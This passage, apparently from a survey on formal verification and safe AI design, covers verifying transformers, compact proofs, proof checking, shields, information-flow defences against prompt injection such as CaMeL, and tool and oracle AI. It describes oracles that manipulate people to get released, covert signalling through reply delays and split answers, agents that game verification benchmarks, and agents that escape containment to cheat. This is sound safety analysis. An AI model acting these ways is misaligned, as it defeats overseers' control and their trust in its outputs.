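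Unlike encoders, language models write one symbol at a time and read their own output. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, a 2023 survey, reports that such transformers can simulate any Turing machine given unlimited intermediate steps. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) extends this to softmax attention. However, according to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the precision this simulation needs grows in proportion to the length of the simulated run. A model using 16-bit numbers doesn't meet this condition. An agent that can store and reread files may get around the limit on context, and unless developers cap its storage or steps, the general undecidability arguments apply again.

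The hardness proofs concern transformers built to encode puzzles and counters. Trained transformers may be easier to verify, as many ReLU networks are, but there is little evidence of this so far. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe transformers as largely out of reach for verifiers, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reports that researchers have done little work on verifying them.

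Most of the practical work gives up completeness. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) calculates bounds for small attention networks that classify handwritten digits, clothes and CIFAR-10 photographs. Given a range for each attention score, the verifier must find the lowest possible weighted average of the values that the positions contribute. The lowest average always occurs with every score at one end of its range, but 100 positions still give 2^100 combinations. Rezazadeh and Davoodi prove that, when the positions are sorted by value, the lowest average occurs with the highest possible scores for all positions below some cut-off and the lowest possible scores for the rest, which leaves only about 100 combinations to check. No sound method that uses only the score ranges can give a tighter bound, but the ranges omit how the scores depend on one another, so the verifier may still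 fail to prove something true.

### Shorter proofs from understanding a model

These verifiers use a network's weights but no explanation of what the network has learned to do with them. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an explanation shortens proofs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer and no ReLU network, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92 per cent of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Gross and colleagues aimed to prove a lower limit on this accuracy with as few arithmetic operations as possible, which was their measure of proof length.

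The weights show that the transformers attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each step up in a number's size multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
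| Also treat sufficiently small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating out averages | 2 million | 34.9% |

The proof with 34 million operations uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Because of this, Gross and colleagues had to check only inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. For example, suppose an input contains 50, 20 and 10 and ends in 30. If the transformer answers 50 when the 10 is changed to 20, when the 20 is changed to 10, and in the other simplified cases, then it also answers 50 for the original input. They also calculated the recurring parts once instead of running the whole transformer each time.

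The last two rows of the table show how understanding a model can tighten a bound without lengthening the proof. Suppose we want the lowest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z). Minimising f and g separately is quick, but it may use two different values of y at once, just as interval arithmetic let x be both 1 and −1 in the absolute value example. If g depends heavily on y and hardly on z, we can average g over z, add this average to f, and minimise only the small remainder separately. Gross and colleagues knew which parts of the transformers barely varied, so they could use this trick, which doubled the proved accuracy.

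They tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds, but how much looser depended on how well the simplified description matched the transformer. Among proofs that treated attention as depending only on the size of a number, the bounds were tighter for transformers that more nearly behaved that way.

Small unexplained errors were the main obstacle. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices that determine attention separately, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof established almost nothing about accuracy. This problem is likely to be worse in networks with many layers.

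The method has since worked on other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains how the ReLU part of a network adds numbers on a clock face, and supports the explanation with a formal proof. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. They couldn't get a useful bound from either of two conflicting explanations published earlier. Their own explanation led to a proof that ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. The verifier's bounds hold even if the explanation is false, because it checks how far the real network departs from the explanation.

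*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations of networks, which is currently a more realistic use for them than certifying safety. A proof of 95 per cent accuracy doesn't identify the inputs on which the network may fail, and those could be the ones that matter most. Unlike a proof of local robustness, however, it covers the whole set of inputs.

### Estimates instead of proofs

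Gross and colleagues suggest that estimating what typically happens might avoid the build-up of worst-case errors. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) proposes a general form of such reasoning, which treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. It is meant for questions about neural networks for which a formal proof is probably impossible.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that classifies an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Finding a catastrophe by random testing would take about 10^18 runs, while estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million. Without assuming independence, one could prove only that the probability is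 at most one in a million. If the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, and the estimate of 10^−18 is too low by a factor of a trillion.

Such an estimate therefore depends on a good explanation of how the parts of the network are related. The Alignment Research Center conjectures that every network has a fairly short explanation that an algorithm can use to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random testing with the same amount of computation. People may be unable to understand the explanation, and the algorithm need not be able to check it, which is a large concession compared with the verifier of Wu, Jaburi and colleagues. The Center argues that a program could build the explanation by observing training, and that accuracy on average over many training runs would be a sufficient guarantee. This would give weak protection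 against an individual network for which the estimate was inaccurate.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes another possible use. An explanation of a network's good behaviour on ordinary inputs could help to flag an input on which the network behaves well for a different reason. Such an input might deserve attention even if the output looks normal.

So far the best results are for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple layered networks with random weights. Its algorithm starts from the average and spread of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes these and some further statistics, without running the network on any input. Wu and colleagues prove that this takes less computation than random sampling, by a factor proportional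 to the number of neurons per layer, if the number of layers is fixed and the permitted error is small enough. The theorem covers networks that use polynomials in place of ReLUs, and it limits only the average error over random choices of weights.

In experiments on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, the algorithm was about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient when it had four. With eight layers, its most elaborate version did worse than sampling. It was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. With a budget equivalent to about 5,700 samples, its typical error was under 30 per cent for events with a probability of around one in 570,000, which sampling on the same budget would almost certainly have missed.

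Training introduces structure that the algorithm doesn't account for. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* describes attempts to explain tiny trained networks that find the second-largest number in a list. For a network with 10 adjustable numbers, the researchers calculated the error rate, about one in 13,000, with a handful of operations. They more or less understood one with 32. For one with 432, they worked out what five of its 16 neurons do, but could not use this to estimate the network's accuracy as well as random testing does. They would consider doing so a major research breakthrough, although the network is millions of times smaller than a large language model.

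## Checking the output instead of the system that produced it

If nobody can yet explain a network with 432 parameters well enough to predict its accuracy, proofs about the models people use are a long way off. Another approach lets the model be any size and use any method, without examining how it works. People act on the model's output only if it comes with a certificate that a small, trusted program can check.

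### Searching and checking

To find the factors of 8,051, one can divide it by each prime number in turn. The first 22 primes fail, and the 23rd, 83, works. Anyone given the answer can confirm it with one multiplication, since 83 × 97 = 8,051. The gap between searching and checking grows quickly. If a number is the product of two 300-digit primes, this search needs more divisions than there are atoms in the observable universe, but a laptop can multiply the two primes in an instant. Faster search methods exist, but the checker doesn't need to know which one produced the answer, because wrong factors would give the wrong product.

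A checker that accepts only certified answers is sound for every possible source. It reduces performance only by rejecting correct answers that the source cannot certify.

Many useful tasks have short certificates. A school timetable is hard to construct, but a program can quickly confirm that no teacher is in two rooms at once. For many yes-or-no questions, only one answer is easy to certify. A delivery route of 90 kilometres proves that a route under 100 kilometres exists, but no known kind of proof that such a route doesn't exist is always short. Some certificates are enormous. A 2016 computer proof by Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek took up about 200 terabytes. It showed that however one colours the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 red or blue, some three of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c².

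For other tasks, no certificate is known. Suppose a city asks an AI whether to charge drivers for entering the centre. A program can confirm that the proposed budget adds up and that every school keeps a bus stop within 500 metres, but not that residents will be better off in ten years, which depends on how people respond to the charge and how one weighs a shopkeeper's losses against cleaner air. A proof that the charge is the best policy in a simulation applies to the city only to the extent that the simulation matches it. *Science of Safe AI* similarly points out that safety depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs assistance.

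### Proof-carrying code

In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee applied certificates to programs from untrusted authors. Their example was the packet filter, a small program that selects network messages for an application. Filters run fastest inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a faulty program can do the most damage. The usual protections check the filter's memory use while it runs, which slows it down, or require its author to use a safer language.

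*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes an alternative:

1. The kernel's developers publish a safety policy, for example that a filter may read only the message it is given.
2. The filter's author writes it in ordinary machine code and attaches a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The kernel reads the code and works out a logical statement which, if true, guarantees that every instruction obeys the policy.
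4. A small checker confirms that the attached proof establishes this statement. The filter then runs without further checks.

If an instruction reads byte number i of a message with n bytes, counting from zero, the statement to be proved includes the condition 0 ≤ i < n. The author might prove this from an earlier test in the program. For a loop, the author supplies an inductive invariant, as Padon and colleagues did for Paxos. The author can't substitute an easier statement, because the kernel computes the statement itself. If someone alters the code in transit, either the proof no longer fits and the kernel rejects the filter, or the proof still fits and the altered filter is also safe.

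Necula's kernel only has to check a proof that someone else found, whereas the Linux verifier for kernel extensions has to find its own. When Necula and Lee tried this on several hand-written filters in 1996, checking each proof took one to three milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than ones protected by the usual methods. Filter writers had to generate the proofs, which Necula and Lee called the main practical difficulty.

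### Shields

An agent that learns by trial and error cannot usually attach a proof to every action. A *shield* does the reasoning in advance. It uses a world model to work out which actions could lead to a violation, and blocks them while leaving the learning algorithm alone. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced the method for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). In its basic form, the algorithm is:

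1. Mark every state that violates the specification.
2. Mark any state in which every available action could lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing new to mark.
4. While the agent runs, allow an action only if it cannot lead to a marked state.

Suppose a robot is moving towards a wall. Each second it can change its speed by up to one metre per second, and it then travels for a second at the new speed. At 4 metres per second, braking as hard as possible carries it forward 3, 2 and then 1 metres, so it needs 6 metres to stop. If it has only 5 metres left, it will crash whatever it does, so the algorithm marks that state.

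Suppose the robot is 9 metres away at a speed of 3. If it speeds up, it will be 5 metres away at a speed of 4, so the shield blocks this. If it keeps its speed, it will be 6 metres away and need only 3 metres to stop, so the shield allows it. An unmarked state always has at least one allowed action, because otherwise step 2 would have marked it. So if the robot starts in an unmarked state, it will always have an allowed action.

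The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. If the brakes might fail for one second, a robot moving at 4 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop instead of 6. A shield that allows for this makes the robot drive more slowly even when its brakes are fine, but one that doesn't may let the robot crash.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020), Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues tested a shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player eats food in a maze and avoids ghosts. The ghosts move unpredictably, so a shield that allowed only completely safe actions would block too much. Their shield blocks an action if it is much more likely to get the player caught than the safest action available. In the smallest maze, the agent lost nearly all its training games without the shield and won most of them with it. The shield also raised the agent's average score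 from below zero to well above it, and the agent needed far fewer games to learn.

The shield increased the reward here partly because getting caught costs points, so most of the blocked actions would have lowered the score anyway. A shield can keep an agent from wasting training on such mistakes. But it cannot raise the best achievable score, and it lowers that score if the best strategy requires a blocked action.

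### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

Finding the proofs, the difficulty Necula and Lee described, has become much easier in mathematics. In the programming language Lean, people can write a proof in enough detail for a small program, the *kernel*, to check every step. Few long proofs existed in this form because writing one took years. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London leads a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. Even the phase funded from 2024 to 2029 is meant to assume some deep results from the 1980s without proof.

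In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude wrote a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Humans guided the agents mainly through occasional remarks about which part to do next.

The agents were unreliable, and early attempts failed because they lost track of the project. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes an agent that approved a false lemma during a review on the last day. Another agent found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove the lemma. Such mistakes wasted time, but they couldn't make the theorem less certain, because Lean's kernel checks every step from the axioms to the final statement. By contrast, when Andrew Wiles presented his proof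 in 1993, reviewers took two months to find a serious gap, and he needed about a year to repair it.

Checking this proof takes much more work than multiplying 83 by 97. Checking all of it from scratch takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores. Anyone with such a machine can repeat the check without trusting Anthropic or Claude. The check still takes little computation compared with the search for the proof, in which the agents produced about six billion *tokens*, the pieces of words that language models write.

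The classification of finite simple groups is a larger example. It lists the building blocks of finite symmetry, and the original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of agents, which produced a 43.1-million-line Lean version in 24 days. The work turned up 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, along with many misprints and minor slips. The most substantial problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, says that their proof takes a different route around it. Nine days later the company released Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, which covers a reference work of roughly 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry.

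A certificate of this kind gives confidence that a result is correct without explaining why. Anthropic published its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without comments, and about two in five of the theorem statements in its files are word-for-word repeats of statements in other files. A version written for people is still better for understanding why the theorem is true.

### What a checked proof leaves to trust

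Readers of a checked proof still have to trust the checker. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a bug that let the kernel accept a proof of a false statement, and therefore of any statement (Lean, 2026). *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes how the kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in another language, also accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug.

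Several people have written independent kernels for Lean, and disagreements between them expose bugs that a single kernel would miss (Lean, 2026). Anthropic also ran its proof through nanoda, one of these kernels. A second checker protects well against accidents because two programs rarely have the same bug, but it protects less well against an AI that searches for whatever the checkers will accept, since it could look for a separate bug in each.

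The axioms a proof uses matter too. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard ones. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a "proof" of a few lines that Lean also marked as correct. It relies on a function for cutting out pieces of text whose compiled version gave a different result from its logical definition. The proof used an additional axiom, in effect that compiled code can be trusted, so the two results produced a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Lean prints the axioms behind a theorem on request, so a careful reader would have noticed the extra one. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* automates this check by testing the list of axioms behind each of its 56 declarations.

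The hardest thing to check is whether the formal statement matches what people meant. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* notes that the kernel guarantees only that the proof establishes the statement supplied. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If we forget "positive", the statement is false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. If we add a condition that no numbers can meet, such as a < b < a, the statement becomes trivially true and the kernel will accept a one-line proof.

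The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, so people can check it by reading it. A program also confirmed that it matches the version in Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups is harder to check because its statement refers to 18 infinite families of groups and 26 individual ones, each of which needs a definition. If the definition of one family were accidentally so broad that it included every simple group, the theorem would be worthless, however long its proof. Mistakes in definitions used only inside a proof are harmless by comparison, since they can't change the meaning of the final statement.

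### Software that AI writes and proves

Proofs about software have the same structure. An AI writes a program and a proof that it meets a specification, and a checker accepts or rejects the pair. Progress on small programs has been fast. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 423 specifications in Lean. The model solved 24.6 per cent with five attempts at each, no reasoning beforehand and no search tool. When it could reason, search Mathlib and build on earlier attempts, it solved 60.3 per cent within ten calls to the model and 95.0 per cent within 50. If the checker is sound, a proof found on the fiftieth call is as trustworthy as one found on the first, so developers can make more attempts without weakening the guarantee.

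Finding the proof has been harder than writing the program. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that when the VeriContest benchmark launched in May 2026, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program on its first attempt for 92 per cent of the problems, but proved a given program correct for only 14 per cent. The second figure is already out of date, as the paper's title suggests.

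Larger projects are harder because one proof may depend on many others. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 projects based on real software, with 2,705 specifications and 90 minutes for each project. The best agent, which also used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3 per cent of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. No agent completed the hardest ten. Newer models would probably do better.

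In five cases that Ye and colleagues examined by hand, an agent made its task easier by replacing an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. The agents then proved all 250 specifications in these cases, compared with 201 when they had to keep the original algorithm. Nobody had told the agents to restrict their programs. They gave up speed for provability because the benchmark rewarded proofs but not speed.

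Verified output can still fail in ways its specification doesn't cover. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that wrote verified solutions to 52 of 100 programming problems of medium difficulty. On the problems' ordinary tests, 44 of these solutions were too slow, two used too much memory and six passed. The specifications defined the correct answer but set no time limit.

A high verification rate can also occur when little has been proved. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published method with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, on a set of short programming problems. The method generates programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, which accepted 99.1 per cent of them. But 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs contained no statement of what their output should be, so the verifier had established little more than that they would finish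 without certain errors. Only 1.9 per cent had a statement that referred to a separately written specification. Vempaty and colleagues caution that the 1.9 per cent figure measures only the form of the proofs, since a statement can be meaningful without such a reference.

Their own system makes every program refer to a specification. Even so, 11 to 15 per cent of its verified programs failed hidden tests on two sets of problems. A weak specification is one possible reason. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result is not negative. A program that always returns 0 meets that specification but gives the wrong answer for the list 5, 3, 7.

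Where the specification is good, the proofs seem to work. Ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a program that compresses files. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that 105 million automated test runs found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but did find two bugs in places the proofs did not cover. One was in an unverified part of lean-zip that reads archive files, and the other was in the software that runs every Lean program. The theorem also does not show that lean-zip makes files smaller, since it would hold for a program that returned its input unchanged.

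### Restricting where an agent's data can go

Many tasks people give AI agents, such as answering email or booking travel, have no formal definition of success, but developers can still specify where information may go. An agent that reads messages and web pages will come across text its user didn't write, and this text should not decide what the agent does. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) enforces this by splitting the agent's work between two language models and an ordinary program.

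Suppose a user asks the agent to send the minutes of Monday's meeting to the address in Dana's last message. One model sees this request, but no messages or documents. It writes a short program that finds Dana's message, extracts an address, finds the minutes and sends them. A second model reads the message and returns the address, but it cannot use any tools. An interpreter runs the program and records where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Before sending the minutes, the interpreter checks this record against a policy, such as sending minutes only to people who already have access to them. If the address belongs to someone else, the interpreter stops and asks the user.

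CaMeL guarantees that text from outside cannot add steps to the program and that no tool call violates the policy. This holds even if both models are unreliable, as long as the interpreter is correct and someone writes suitable policies. Cedar also checks each tool call, but its rules use only the current request, whereas CaMeL's interpreter tracks where the data came from.

The guarantee does not cover the content of the data. Dana's message may contain the wrong address, and a summary of a misleading document may be misleading too.

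On AgentDojo, a set of everyday tasks for agents in areas such as email, banking and travel, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without these restrictions. It also used nearly three times as many tokens. The restrictions hurt performance most when the next step depends on something the agent hasn't read yet. If the user says "do whatever is on the list in Dana's message", the model that writes the program cannot see the list, so it can't plan the steps.

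Later systems relax or extend the design. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes Fides, which also labels data and checks policies before each action. Its planner can ask an isolated model about untrusted text, but the model may answer only in a limited form, such as yes or no. This lets the agent adjust its plan based on the text but limits how much the text can influence it.

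*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Such agents normally decide each click after seeing the result of the last one. In this design, the planner has to write the whole plan before it sees the screen, with branches for the situations it expects. The best models kept at most 57 per cent of their usual performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, although some smaller models improved. The loss is much greater than on AgentDojo, probably because it is harder to predict what will appear on a screen than which steps an email task will need.

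## Tool AI and oracle AI: restricting what a system may do

CaMeL limits which actions an agent may take. A stricter proposal is to build AI that takes no actions at all. An *oracle AI* only answers questions. A *tool AI* computes and presents options, and a person decides and acts. An *agent* chooses and carries out actions to achieve a goal. If you need to get to the airport, an oracle can tell you that the bridge route will take 40 minutes, a tool can list three routes with their times and tolls, and an agent can drive you there.

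### A route planner whose advice is always followed

These categories depend partly on how people use a program. A delivery company's route planner is a tool if it displays three routes and each driver picks one. If the company then orders drivers to take the top route listed, the same code determines where every van goes, much as if it were steering them. This is still true if drivers have a right to refuse but never use it.

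How the planner selects its output matters more for safety. A planner that picks the fastest route in current traffic ignores the effects of its own advice. But if its developers train it to minimise the error in its predicted arrival times, it can score better by sending everyone down a slow road that always takes an hour than down a faster one where the time varies. The drivers then lose time because of the planner's objective, even though it only recommends routes.

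Like other restrictions on output, the tool and oracle restrictions don't limit what the system computes. People can easily prove that a program prints only "yes" or "no", but the proof doesn't show how the program chooses between them. A system that tries to answer truthfully and one that will lie as soon as lying serves its goals may give the same answers for years.

Developers can limit an oracle's abilities as well as its output. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) considers oracles that do only mathematics. If such an oracle attaches a checkable proof to each answer, users can check that the answer is correct, whatever the oracle's goals.

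### Karnofsky's proposal and Yudkowsky's reply

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI, for neglecting the distinction between tools and agents. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his main example, Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise.

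*Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions, in which tools and agents both use the available data to calculate which action would maximise some quantity. An agent then executes that action. A tool instead summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely intermediate effects and other actions that would score well. For example, an AI asked to prevent human suffering might find two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. An agent might carry out the first plan, whereas a person using a tool would see both and reject the first.

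Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Institute, replied that a system able to plan across the whole world would be very different from Google Maps. Drivers care about a few properties of a route, and programmers know what they are. A plan to cure cancer might have millions of consequences, too many for anyone to read, so the system would have to select which ones to report. To select well, it would need an accurate model of what people would object to, and building one is much of the difficulty of giving an agent good goals.

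This reply is strongest for plans that nobody can check, and weaker for the many tasks where a person can judge the options or the answer comes with a certificate. Language models also turned out to be more like Karnofsky's tools than many people expected. The first widely used ones could write essays and code, but did nothing until someone typed a request.

Yudkowsky has also argued that every oracle is like an agent. According to the wiki entry *Oracle AI*, his argument is that an oracle must select correct beliefs from a much larger number of incorrect ones, and that this selection is an optimisation process with a goal. But a pocket calculator also selects one correct answer from many wrong ones, and it has no preferences about the world. The argument needs a further reason to think that an oracle's goal would extend to events outside the oracle.

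If an oracle does have such goals, it can pursue them through its answers. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examines ways to control an oracle and finds considerable difficulties even with this narrow approach. According to *Oracle AI*, the paper discusses physical security, the risk that the oracle manipulates people, which questions are safe to ask, and *utility indifference*, which adjusts the system's rewards so that it gains nothing by making a particular event more or less likely. Physical security doesn't stop an oracle from persuading the person who reads its answers, so later designs focus on what it can gain by doing so.

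### An oracle scored only when nobody reads its answer

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two oracle designs meant to be safe even under worst-case assumptions. The paper assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and seeks only to maximize its reward, that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and that release would give it the highest reward available.

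Their *counterfactual oracle* answers without any information about whether anyone will read its answer. With a small probability e, the system hides the answer from everyone. A machine then waits for the event the oracle was asked about, scores the answer and rewards the oracle based on the score. Otherwise, the system gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down before people read the answer.

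Suppose the question is what a company's profit F will be, and the oracle answers o. The score could be −(F − o)², which is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. The oracle's expected reward is then

e × (average of −(F − o)² when nobody reads o) + (1 − e) × 0.

If F has average m and variance v when nobody reads the answer, this equals

−e × [v + (o − m)²].

The oracle cannot change m or v, because an answer that nobody reads cannot affect the profit. It controls only (o − m)², so its best answer is m. An answer that would trick people into releasing the oracle or buying the company's shares gains it nothing, because the oracle's reward is zero whenever anyone reads the answer. The same reasoning works for any *proper scoring rule*, which gives the highest expected score for stating the true average.

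Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed the actual profit to 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 and the network published a forecast of 6, the company made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. As training went on, the error in hidden forecasts fell to zero but the error in published ones did not. For the same company, an oracle scored on its published forecasts could have answered 10.5 and been exactly right, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but only because its own forecast had raised the profit.

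The counterfactual oracle therefore predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, which is what people want from a warning. If it forecasts 300 deaths in a flood and the town evacuates, the forecast turns out to be false because the warning worked. An oracle scored on published forecasts would lose reward for such a warning.

The design does not work for questions whose answers can be scored only after someone acts on them. If people ask for a new drug, nobody sees the proposed drug in the episodes where the answer is hidden, so nobody can test it. They can ask whether an existing treatment works, but only if doctors will run the trial even when the answer stays hidden.

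The argument also assumes that the oracle affects the world only through its answers, and that it cannot tamper with the scoring or influence which answers the system hides. With the score above, a hidden answer never earns more than zero, so an oracle that could prevent the hiding would gain by doing so. Finally, the argument assumes that training has produced an oracle that maximises this reward, and only for the current question.

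The oracle's users have to follow rules too. If the system hides one oracle's answer, they must not ask a second oracle the same question. Otherwise the first oracle's best forecast is for a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, and this brings back the influence the design was meant to remove.

The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so if e is 1 per cent, it learns from about 100 of every 10,000 questions. A higher e speeds up learning but leaves users with fewer answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes hiding answers only inside the model that the oracle uses for planning. Users then see every answer, but the forecasts depend on how well that model describes a world in which no one reads the answers.

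### An oracle that chooses from a list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, picks its answer from a list that people have judged safe. A choice among n answers carries at most log₂ n bits of information, which is 5 bits for 32 answers and 10 bits for 1,024. This limit holds whatever the oracle's objective is, so it doesn't depend on an argument about incentives.

However, limiting how much information an oracle can send does not limit the harm that information can cause. A one-bit answer can start a war if a general has asked the oracle whether to launch a missile. The limit also fails if the oracle has another way to send signals. For example, an oracle that can choose among eight recognisable delays before it replies can convey three extra bits.

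People always read this oracle's answers, so it can still make its forecasts come true. If it predicts which share will rise most this week, investors may buy that share because of the prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions for which announcing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. For example, forecasting which of 32 molecules will bind most strongly to a protein doesn't affect the chemistry.

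In return, the oracle can help with decisions that people can judge only after acting on them. A funder choosing among research projects could fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The counterfactual oracle can't do this, because the funder has to know the oracle's answer to act on it.

Long answers are harder to check because even a short email carries hundreds of bits, and splitting an answer between oracles can defeat the safety check. Suppose two oracles each supply five bits of a ten-bit answer. People may have checked all 32 possible contributions from each oracle without checking all 1,024 combinations. If nobody can score either half until both have arrived, each oracle could supply half of a message that gets them both released. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require people to check and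 reward each part before asking for the next, which excludes questions whose parts make sense only together. A single oracle rewarded over many questions could spread a dangerous message across its answers in the same way, so its reward must also depend only on the current answer.

### How tools become agents

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outperform tools for two reasons. First, a tool has to wait for a person, who is slow and expensive. A system that steers a car is of little use if someone must approve each turn of the wheel. Second, thinking well involves choosing actions, such as which data to study, which calculation to run next and when to look something up. A system that learns to make these choices should give better answers than one that doesn't, even if people want only answers.

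The wide use of agents in 2026 supports the argument about speed. The agents that wrote the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem could try a step, read the checker's response and try again without a person relaying each error message. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes agents called "AI scientists" that generate hypotheses, propose experiments and analyse data. Laboratories have confirmed findings from several of them, but examples of the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis are still often anecdotal.

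Incidents that same year also illustrated why people wanted tool AI. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection.

Gwern's argument about thinking doesn't require such wide access to the world. A system can learn which calculation to run next with access only to a proof checker. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) similarly objects to picturing advanced AI as a single mind pursuing its goals, and proposes that general intelligence could take the form of a comprehensive set of AI services.

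But a service that answers general questions can easily become part of an agent. Anyone who can query an oracle can write a short program that repeats three steps:

1. Ask the oracle what a capable person would do next to reach a certain goal, given the record so far.
2. Carry out the answer.
3. Add the result to the record and return to step 1.

Even if the oracle stores nothing between questions and the program is only a few lines long, together they pursue a goal, keep a record of what happened and adapt to setbacks. Developers turn language models into agents in much the same way.

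Guarantees about single answers don't automatically apply to the loop. People have checked a low-bandwidth oracle's answers individually, not as a sequence. A counterfactual oracle fits the loop badly because it answers as if nobody will read its answers, whereas the loop acts on every one.

So restricting a system to answering questions can prevent it from acting on its own, but its users can still build an agent from it. A gateway like the one that enforces Cedar's rules could at least check each action in step 2 of the loop before the program carries it out.

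### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious current proposal for a non-agentic system in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and the ability to act in the world. Their *Scientist AI* would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would only estimate probabilities.

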